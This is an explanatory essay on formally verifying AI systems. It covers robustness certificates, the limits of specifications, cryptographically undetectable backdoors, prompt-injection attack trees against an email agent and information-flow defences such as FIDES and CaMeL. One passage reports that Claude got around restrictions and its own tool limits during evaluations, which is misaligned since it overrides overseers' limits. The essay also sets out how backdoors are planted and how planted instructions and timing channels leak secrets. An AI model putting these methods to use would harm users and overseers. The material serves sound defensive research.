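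For some images, no such function exists. A good photograph of the owner, held up to the camera, may produce the same pixels as the owner's face. Language models have the same problem with tokens, the words or pieces of words that they read and write. An explanation of how to handle a poison can consist of the same tokens whether a laboratory technician or a murderer asked for it, so the tokens in the reply don't by themselves determine whether it is harmful.

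Developers could instead store the truth about who is at the door in the concrete state, next to the image. The abstraction map then only has to delete the image, but the model now needs a rule for which images the camera can produce when a stranger is at the door. If the rule allows every image, the proof fails because some of those images look exactly like the owner. To narrow the rule, somebody has to write down what strangers look like.

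Seshia, Desai and colleagues suggest a partial solution in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. They start from a description of a scene, such as the cars, pedestrians and road in front of a vehicle, and use a "rendering" function to turn it into an image. This function runs in the opposite direction to an abstraction map and is much easier to write, as computer games show. Developers can then require the network to give similar outputs for similar scenes. They could also require it to detect every pedestrian in the description. But a proof that the network meets these requirements would cover only rendered images, so its value on a real street would depend on how closely those images match what the camera records.

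### What robustness certificates guarantee

Local robustness can be certified without an abstraction map. A certificate for one image and a radius *ε* guarantees that every image within distance *ε* of it gets the same label, though that label may be wrong.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) obtain such certificates from a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the lock accepts an image *x* if its score *f*(*x*) is positive, and changing an image by a distance *r* changes the score by at most *Kr*. Then no change smaller than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can reverse the decision. If the score is 0.5 and *K* is 1, the certified radius is 0.5.

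One can calculate a valid *K* by multiplying the limits for the individual layers, but the result may be far too pessimistic. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give *K* = 1,024, which reduces the radius to less than 0.0005. Hu and colleagues therefore build their networks from operations that never increase distances, and mostly preserve them exactly, so that *K* stays at 1. This avoids the case splitting that makes other verifiers slow, and it works for networks with two billion parameters:

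| Images | Parameters | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 labels) | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 labels) | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certification greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers have been more than 80% accurate for years. Training for the larger radius lowers accuracy by another 16 percentage points. Larger networks do better, though, and Hu and colleagues were still seeing gains at the largest size they tried.

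The certified changes are also very small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Brightening every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, changes the image by √3,072/255, or about 55/255. This is outside the smallest radius in the table, and brightening every value by 2/255 puts the image outside the 108/255 radius. A manufacturer who is worried about lighting would do better to verify changes in brightness alone.

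According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the other leading method for this kind of distance is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label the classifier gives most often. Shifting the original image slightly hardly changes the mix of noisy copies, so a label with a clear majority keeps it. The method works with any classifier, but it estimates the majority from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

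### Specifications from data and from other models

Certificates of this kind use labelled examples as the specification. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) criticises this practice for defining correct behaviour only in small neighbourhoods around the examples, and proposes extracting specifications from the network's activity instead. For example, developers might find that certain neurons are active, and others inactive, for nearly all training images of strangers. They can then try to prove that the lock rejects every image that produces this pattern.

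A pattern can cover images far from any training example, but it comes from the network the developers are trying to check. If the network has learned to recognise the owner by a pair of glasses, a stranger with similar glasses may not produce the "stranger" pattern. The theorem could then be true without applying to that stranger.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network, called a specification network, to express what people can't write in logic. A property might be "if the second network detects a pedestrian, the first one brakes". A verifier can analyse both networks together, but it can prove only that they agree. If both miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, the property still holds, and networks trained on similar photographs may well miss the same pedestrians.

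Developers of language models often have another model judge whether a reply is harmful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which argues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives a low rank to specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI system. Even a perfect proof would show only that the judge never objects, so a reply that fools the judge would count as safe.

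One could also ask a language model to translate the requirement into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A verifier may then prove a property that differs from the requirement.

### How much can people specify?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a learned component may be impossible to specify if its task resembles a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. They recommend specifying the whole system instead. For example, "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is a precise requirement that doesn't mention images. They think a "likely specification" inferred from the component's behaviour could be enough for testing it.

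In the later paper on neural networks, Seshia and colleagues also list properties of the component itself that people can write down. A loan classifier should be monotonic, so that a higher income, with everything else the same, never turns an approval into a refusal. It should be fair to applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature. A car detector should give the same answer wherever the car appears in the picture.

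These requirements are useful, but they all compare a network's answers to different inputs, so a network that always gives the same answer satisfies them all. Proving that a network meets them can rule out particular faults, but evidence that it does its task well still has to come from labelled data.

Sceptics doubt that formal specifications can describe much of the outside world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be hard to collect accurate enough data about initial conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker estimates that one proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". They like the idea of formally verified software but don't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

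These are strong objections to a theorem like "the model's replies never help anybody to do harm", which depends on what people do with the replies. They don't apply to monotonicity, because that property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. The two sides agree about much of the present situation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that specifications become harder to write as systems operate in more open-ended settings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on formal verification but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The two sides disagree mainly about how far further research could get.

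### Testing a leaf of the attack tree

An analyst without a theorem must still decide whether to mark a leaf such as "a stranger gets the network to accept" as possible. One repeatable success by the attacker is enough, because it supplies the transition that a valid base attack needs. Failed attempts are harder to interpret.

If *n* independent trials each have the same unknown probability *p* of a false acceptance, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

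To lower the bound to one in a million, the manufacturer therefore needs about three million trials with no false acceptances. At one trial per second, this takes 35 days. If there is one false acceptance, the manufacturer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

The bound applies only to visitors who resemble those in the trials. Suppose the network accepts anybody who wears a certain patterned scarf, and one visitor in ten million wears it. There is a 74% chance that none of the three million test visitors wears it. In that case, the manufacturer correctly concludes that the false acceptance rate for ordinary visitors is below one in a million, but a burglar who finds out about the scarf gets in every time.

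Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network can improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If *p*, the chance that a random attempt succeeds, is one in a million, a million random attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This is hardly a threat to a door that takes a few seconds per visitor, but a program can easily send a million requests to an online service.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs, apparently for a fixed prompt. Such a bound is useful to a company that always sends the same prompt, but if users write the prompts, an attacker can look for one with a much higher probability of harm.

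Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs have to guess which inputs matter, so their tests do not reliably find adversarial inputs or hidden backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend giving auditors access to the weights and to information about how the developers trained the system. Access to the weights lets auditors search for failures much more effectively.

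### What adaptive attackers found

Defences can perform far worse against a determined attacker than in ordinary trials. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read. In their developers' reported tests, most of these defences had stopped almost all attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

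The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose search programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their programs more computing power and tuned them to each defence. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario they tried.

The 3/*n* rule would not have helped the developers, because a collection of old attacks is not a random sample of future ones, and publishing a defence gives attackers a reason to invent new ones. Adaptive tests are much better evidence, but they can prove only that an attack is possible. They can't prove that none exists, because other attackers, or the same ones with more time and money, might find one that the tests missed.

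If nobody has yet managed to make the model do X, an attack tree shouldn't treat X as impossible. In the corresponding Kripke structure, the cautious choice is to include a transition in which the model does X. Leaving it out would make every later proof depend on an assumption that the tests don't support.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests can't always solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With this key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from one trained honestly.

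One of their theorems applies to every kind of classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The company adds a small circuit that treats part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit reverses the decision. A bank that can only submit applications can't find any on which the two classifiers differ, because it would have to forge a signature. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit will stay hidden from a bank that examines the weights.

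Another theorem covers that case, but only for certain training methods. The main example is random Fourier features, which calculates many cosines with random weights and then learns how to combine them. The company runs the exact algorithm on the exact data that the bank prescribed. It cheats only by drawing the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to an input then shifts the cosines by half a period. Since cos(*z* + π) = −cos *z*, this reverses their signs and therefore the decision.

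The bank can't detect this efficiently even if it has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple ReLU network, assuming that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern hidden in random data. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

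This limits what a robustness certificate can do. Suppose an efficient program issues only correct certificates. It can't certify the backdoored cosine network at a radius large enough to include the secret change, because every input has a close neighbour with the opposite decision. If it often certified honest networks of the same type at that radius, the bank could use it to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the theorem. The program can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks at that radius either.

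Hu and colleagues' certificates avoid this problem because they depend on the network's structure. If a check of the weights confirms that *K* is at most 1, no change within the certified radius can reverse the decision, whoever trained the network. A buyer who wants protection from small secret changes should insist on a design that allows this check, because the guarantee may be impossible to add later.

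Goldwasser and colleagues describe the cosine network as a proof of concept, and developers don't train large models this way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't compare the company's power with that of an attacker without the key. Such an attacker may find equally small changes, because ordinary networks are often fragile. The 2026 paper constructs backdoors whose key provably gives a very large advantage. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to standard types of image classifier, under the assumption about sparse patterns.

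Attackers who can only tamper with the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that enters the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the network can learn from these labels which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In Kaneko's experiments with four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

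The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get before the first attack. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't apply if the attacker controls the random numbers used in training or writes the weights directly, as the company in the bank's case could.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could ask the company to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers supplied by the bank. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof is much less useful if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to choose the method. Further training by the bank may not help either, because the company can build the network so that the usual training updates don't change it.

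*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without looking for them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

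The same idea works for a learned model if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the price of a flat rises linearly with its area, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for 100 square metres. If the model gives $200,000 for 40 square metres and $300,000 for 60, the defender can extend the straight line through these points to get $500,000 for 100, without querying the model on the corrupted input.

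With many input variables, the method picks two random points on a line through the input being checked, extrapolates linearly from the model's answers at those points to estimate the correct output for that input, and takes the median of several attempts. It chooses the points so that each on its own looks like an ordinary random input, and the attacker can't have corrupted the answers to many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate. Adding variables doesn't increase the number of queries, but it amplifies small errors in the model's answers, roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

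Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it only tests points near the input. An attacker who wants to control one decision can corrupt the model's outputs at all of those points while hardly changing its average accuracy.

The 2024 method makes no assumption about who trained the model, and the defender can check its average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples. But it requires the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another function with a suitable structure, such as a shallow decision tree. This may be a reasonable approximation for house prices. For the lock, the manufacturer would have to know that the function from pixels to "owner" or "stranger" has such a structure, even though nobody can write that function down.

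## Can a system be proved safe whatever its learned part does?

Developers who can't write down what a network should do can still specify it as *w*:[true, true] in Morgan's notation, which lets the network set its output *w* to any value from any starting state. A trained network refines this specification as long as it stops and changes only *w*, so nobody has to examine the weights. The developers then put all the restrictions into ordinary code around the network and prove the safety property for the whole system.

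### A component that may do anything

Such a system repeats these steps forever:

```
a := any action                        (the learned component chooses)
if allowed(state, a):  perform a
else:                  perform a safe default
```

Let *f* be the set of safe states. The developers prove that every initial state is in *f*, and that neither an allowed action nor the default action ever leads out of *f*. By induction, AG *f* holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the network picks *a*. Since refinement is monotonic, the developers can replace "any action" with any network they like, and retrain it every night, without redoing the proof, as they would have to if it were about the network itself.

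Suppose the face-recognition lock also has a keypad. Its manufacturer can prove in this way that the door never opens without the right PIN, whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't cover a stranger who knows the PIN, because only the network can keep that person out.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has a theorem of this form for agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses how to use tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. A solver checks each action the model proposes against the safety conditions. Induction on the length of the run then shows that every reachable state satisfies those conditions, even if the model is hostile. The proof assumes that every action passes through the solver and has only the effects the solver considered.

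Both assumptions are part of the condition that the network changes only *w*. The other condition, that the network stops, is easy to enforce with a time limit, because the loop can perform the default action if no answer arrives. It is harder to keep a model from changing anything except *w*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believes that several cybersecurity incidents during its evaluations would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

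Kammüller's framework, the IIIf, suits this kind of analysis because it was first built to study insider threats. An insider already has a key or a password, so the analyst asks what that access allows and doesn't rely on good intentions. According to Kammüller, the framework handles the best-known patterns in a standard guide to insider threats, and its case studies include aeroplane security and auctions. *Exploring rationality of self awareness in social networking* (2021) deals with unintentional insiders, who do harm without meaning to. An employee who obeys a forged email is one, and a language model that obeys instructions hidden in a message is in much the same position. In the Kripke structure, the language model becomes another actor, with a transition for every action it can take.

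### Backup controllers and shields

Control engineers used this design long before language models existed. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs a machine as long as a simple, verified backup could still keep the machine safe. A monitor switches to the backup just before that stops being true, so the complicated controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

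A shield intervenes in single decisions instead of taking over. Developers calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state. They start with all the states that aren't already a disaster and remove any state where every available action might lead outside the set. They repeat this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead outside the remaining set.

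For example, a cart is moving towards a wall. At each step, it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves forward by its new speed. If it brakes at every step from speed 3, it covers 2 units, then 1, and then stops, so it must start at least 3 units from the wall. For speed 3, the calculation removes distances 0 and 1 in the first round, because the cart hits the wall at once even if it brakes. It removes distance 2 in the second round, because braking leads to speed 2 at distance 0, which the first round removed. At speed 3 and distance 5, the shield permits only braking, and at distance 6 it also lets the cart hold its speed.

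A shield built from Prebet and colleagues' control envelope would have prevented every crash that their first network caused in normal traffic, by making the car brake. But a shield depends on accurate information about the state. If a second network estimates the distance to the next car from camera images, its mistakes can make the shield permit a fatal action. The shield's check then relies on a learned component, so the proof depends on what that component does. For the same reason, no shield can stop the face-recognition lock from admitting strangers, because the only evidence about who is at the door comes from the network.

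### An email assistant in the Refinement-Risk cycle

An email assistant is a better case, because ordinary software can read the recipient of each message. Suppose Alice has an agent that can read her mailbox and send email. The mailbox contains a secret message from her lawyer. Anybody can write to Alice, including an outsider who wants the secret.

**First model.** The language model may read any message and send any text to anybody. For each text *t*, let *D*(*t*) be the set of messages that *t* may depend on. The goal is a state in which an outsider has received a text that may depend on the lawyer's message. This attack tree reaches it:

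- Secret reaches outsider (AND, in this order)
  - The outsider sends Alice a message that contains instructions
  - The assistant reads the lawyer's message
  - The assistant reads the outsider's message
  - The model obeys the text in the message and sends the secret

The last leaf is possible because the learned model may send anything. The tree stays valid even without the steps that involve the outsider's message, since an unrestricted model may also send the secret unprompted. Training the learned model to ignore planted instructions would make the attack rarer but wouldn't change the formal model of the system.

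In the **second model**, the assistant's software stores labels recording where its data came from and checks each send. Let *R*(*m*) be the set of people who may read the message *m*, for example its sender and its recipients. The software sends *t* to a person *r* only if *r* is in *R*(*m*) for every *m* in *D*(*t*). The abstraction map deletes the stored labels. Every step of the second model was already possible in the first, so the second model refines the first.

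The safety property is that nobody has received a text that may depend on a message closed to them. It holds at the start because nobody has received anything. Reading a message preserves it because nothing is sent. Sending a text preserves it because the check has just established that the text cannot depend on a message closed to the recipient. AG therefore holds, and the attack goal is unreachable.

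The proof holds only if *D*(*t*) is large enough. Reading a text is not a safe way to rule out that it contains the secret, because "any text" includes texts that encode it. This is the refinement paradox again, so the software must assume that whatever a model writes depends on everything the model has read in that conversation.

This assumption makes the assistant nearly useless. If it reads one message from Bob and one from Carol, only Alice may read both, so it can't reply to Bob. Checking an EF formula such as "the assistant can read both messages and then reply to Bob" would reveal the problem.

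In the third model, the developers split the work between two language models. One, the planner, sees Alice's request but refers to messages only by labels such as "message 1". The other, which has no tools, reads only Bob's message and drafts a reply. The draft depends only on Bob's message and Alice's request, so the software may send it to Bob if Alice's request contains nothing secret.

The third model refines the first but not the second, because it allows a send that the second forbids. The same induction proves the safety property again. Developers who loosen a check have to return to the last model that allowed the behaviour they want to restore.

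Suppose they then let the assistant open web pages. A web address can contain the secret, and whoever runs the website sees the address. The goal is reachable again without any email, so opening a page has to count as sending its address to the website's owner. The theorem about the third model is still true, but it doesn't cover the new assistant because that model has no browser.

### What the checks cost

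*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a real assistant of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source. Before every tool call, a policy engine applies two kinds of rule. Data may go only to people allowed to read it, and actions with serious consequences may not depend on untrusted text. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in variables, and a second model without tools can answer questions about their contents.

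Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated environments. The underlying language model was GPT-4o, from 2024. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
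| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either, though this result depends partly on what counts as an attack. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed all such cases by hand and excluded those in which the policy had stopped the action, those in which it permitted the action, and those that only altered some text.

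Part of the lost usefulness comes from weak models. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy engine can't distinguish this from obeying a planted instruction, however good the model is.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the models more strictly. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a small Python program. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance.

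CaMeL looked less useful in later tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on all 97 tasks with no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Of the rest, 22 failed because the plan was wrong, and CaMeL's checks stopped most or all of the other 26.

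A blocked task wastes less effort if the system rejects the plan before running it, which is what Nikolaou and colleagues' own tool does. CaMeLoT turns the Python plan into a finite-state machine and gives it to a model checker along with formulas such as this one:

```
AG ( call_send_direct_message  ⟶  recipient_trusted )
```

If the formula is false, the model checker returns a path that violates it, and the language model has to repair the plan. This resembles a small, automatic RR-cycle, since each bad path determines what the next plan must exclude. But the new plan doesn't have to refine the old one and may do something quite different.

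CaMeLoT can also check the order of actions. In a scenario about a security team, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, including one that disconnected a computer before confirming that it was the affected machine. A simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each call separately, caught only one. Some rules can't be checked in advance because they depend on who has access to a file when the call is made. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of the 28 security policies from CaMeL's evaluation and left the rest to CaMeL's checks during the run.

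### Mistakes in the tracking

All these designs rely on the software that keeps track of where data came from, and that software can be wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's interpreter that goes back to a classic example from the 1970s. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
tmp := true;  rich := true
if balance > threshold:  tmp := false
if tmp:                  rich := false
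if rich:                 email the outsider
```

The balance is secret, and *tmp* and *rich* both start as true. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program assigns to it under a secret condition, but only if that assignment runs. If the balance is high, the program sets *tmp* to false and the interpreter marks it as secret. The program then skips the assignment to *rich*, which stays true and unmarked. If the balance is low, *tmp* stays true and unmarked, so the program sets *rich* to false and the interpreter leaves it unmarked. In both cases the interpreter treats *rich* as public, even though its value reveals whether the balance is high.

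They found a second leak, outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover its retry loop, so a program could use the loop to repeat this and extract the whole secret bit by bit.

Garby and colleagues address this problem with a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, that every program in the language has a form of noninterference that allows for chance and ignores whether the program stops. This includes programs that ask a language model for code and then run it. The theorem applies to the interpreter that calls the language model, so the verified design has no separate, unverified implementation.

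On the banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Those two attacks don't contradict the proved theorem, because the language lets programmers declare chosen data trustworthy. Reviewers can see and question these declarations in the program, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are justified.

*PerMIT* (2026) applies the same approach to an agent's long-term memory, where a planted instruction could otherwise remain for weeks before taking effect. Its theorems, also checked in Lean, hold even if the attacker supplies every tool output, everything the user pastes in and the quarantined model's answers. This assumption is very nearly the specification [true, true]. *PerMIT* acknowledges that it leaves open a flow from text the agent has composed to tools that handle data.

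### When the planner has to cooperate

CaMeL's separation of plan and data protects the plan from outsiders, but the planner, a privileged model, can still write a harmful program if it misunderstands Alice or pursues some aim of its own, even when it has read no untrusted text. FIDES's rule about trusted sources has the same gap, because a planner that has seen only trusted text automatically passes it. Only the rules on what may be sent to whom restrict a planner that doesn't cooperate.

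A CaMeL agent also needs its instructions to come from a trusted user, and this condition fails when agents instruct each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with three CaMeL agents. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. That agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database. It never reached the first two agents' planners, but it reached the notification agent's planner in the summary, as part of the request. That planner treated the planted text as an instruction, so the agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

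This doesn't contradict monotonicity, because the notification agent's contract has the precondition that its instructions are trustworthy, and the first agent violated that precondition. A component with the specification [true, true] has no precondition that could be violated.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the system by giving each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data that its planner can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. They then measured how often attacks succeeded in a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model:

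| Language model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling it immune, because adaptive attackers in large competitions have succeeded against every leading model. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The second channel lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planner had to finalize its program before it saw any data.

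In these experiments, Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules on what may go to whom. The zeros in the table therefore show only that planted text didn't hijack the planners, not that the system is protected against a planner that misbehaves for other reasons.

Such planners exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company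 cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases don't show how often a planner exceeds its instructions, but one is enough to justify a transition. A developer who leaves out "the planner does something nobody asked for" is assuming it won't happen, and Anthropic has seen that assumption fail with its own model. The cases involving the fetching tool are also a warning about the checks. If a model can get around a limit, the limit doesn't cover everything the tool can do, and a proof that assumes it does doesn't apply to the actual tool.

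### What the outsider can still do

Even a perfect check cannot stop attacks that use only the actions it permits. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent under attack with a reference agent that follows its plan, both behind a monitor that allows only certain tools and arguments. When the comparison found an agent insecure, the reason was usually that planted text had caused a call that the monitor allowed but the reference agent could not have made. Coarser barriers allow more calls of this kind. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a planted instruction can still make the agent send secrets out in a plausible message.

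Alice's assistant checks who may read each text, so this message would not get out. But the outsider can still plant a false statement, for example that a project is cancelled. If Alice asks the assistant to send her manager a summary, and the manager may read all the messages involved, the false statement goes with it. The secrecy theorem still holds. FIDES would require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to come from trusted sources, but it allows untrusted text in the body, because otherwise the assistant couldn't summarise anything from the web.

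Untrusted data can also affect which of the plan's existing actions the system takes. If Alice's plan is to accept an invitation when the date is free and decline it otherwise, the sender can influence which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their guarantee permits it.

FIDES can pass the planner an answer drawn from untrusted or secret text if the answer is only "yes" or "no", because one bit can't contain an instruction. But twenty such answers together can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a policy that relies on short answers should also limit their number.

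A system can leak secrets even if it never sends them directly. Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES prevents direct flows of data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in which order, may still learn something, and the proof leaves out timing and the length of network packets. An unrestricted model could deliberately encode secrets in the timing of its replies. If Bob can tell in which of 1,024 seconds a reply arrived, the delay carries 10 bits, and two replies are enough for a four-digit PIN. The software could reduce this leak by sending all email on the hour, but the delays would annoy Alice. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference but judged it too restrictive, since an agent that had read anything secret could hardly do anything visible afterwards.

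The checks help least when the answer itself is harmful. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless and doesn't check them. If Alice asks which of two medicines she can safely combine with a third, the software can prove that the reply reaches only Alice and that the assistant ordered nothing from a pharmacy. But the specification [true, true] still allows the reply to name the wrong medicine.

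## What would a certificate assume, and what do regulators accept?

A proof that Alice's email assistant keeps a secret establishes only a conditional: *if* certain assumptions hold, the secret is safe. Isabelle can check that the conclusion follows, but people have to check the assumptions in some other way. A refinement proof makes at least four:

- The model matches the world, so every step that the real system can take has a counterpart in the Kripke structure. The warning app fails here, because real people can leave a pub whenever they like.
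- The attacker has only the powers that the model provides.
- The proved property is the one people wanted.
- The code, the proof tools and the hardware work as described.

Each of these assumptions has failed in a system that somebody had proved correct.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In 2017, Fonseca and co-authors examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs that they keep data consistent across several computers. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the Fonseca paper's count of 16 bugs, which reviewers found by reading and testing the code. Some bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results, and others invalidated the guarantees.

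Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. For example, the proofs assumed that this layer would handle network packets in a certain way, and it didn't. Three more were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once, so a bank could carry out the same withdrawal twice and still satisfy it. The last two were in the verification tools, which could accept an incorrect program if the prover crashed.

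Fonseca and co-authors found no bugs in the protocols, which were the proofs' main subject. Similar unverified systems do have such bugs, so the proofs were useful, but mistakes remained at the edges of what they covered. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, recommends testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces (feeding them many random or malformed inputs). In the face-recognition lock, one such interface is the code that turns the network's output into a signal to the bolt. It might be only a few dozen lines long, and a proof about the controller would probably assume that it works correctly.

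### Two sound proofs and an insecure network

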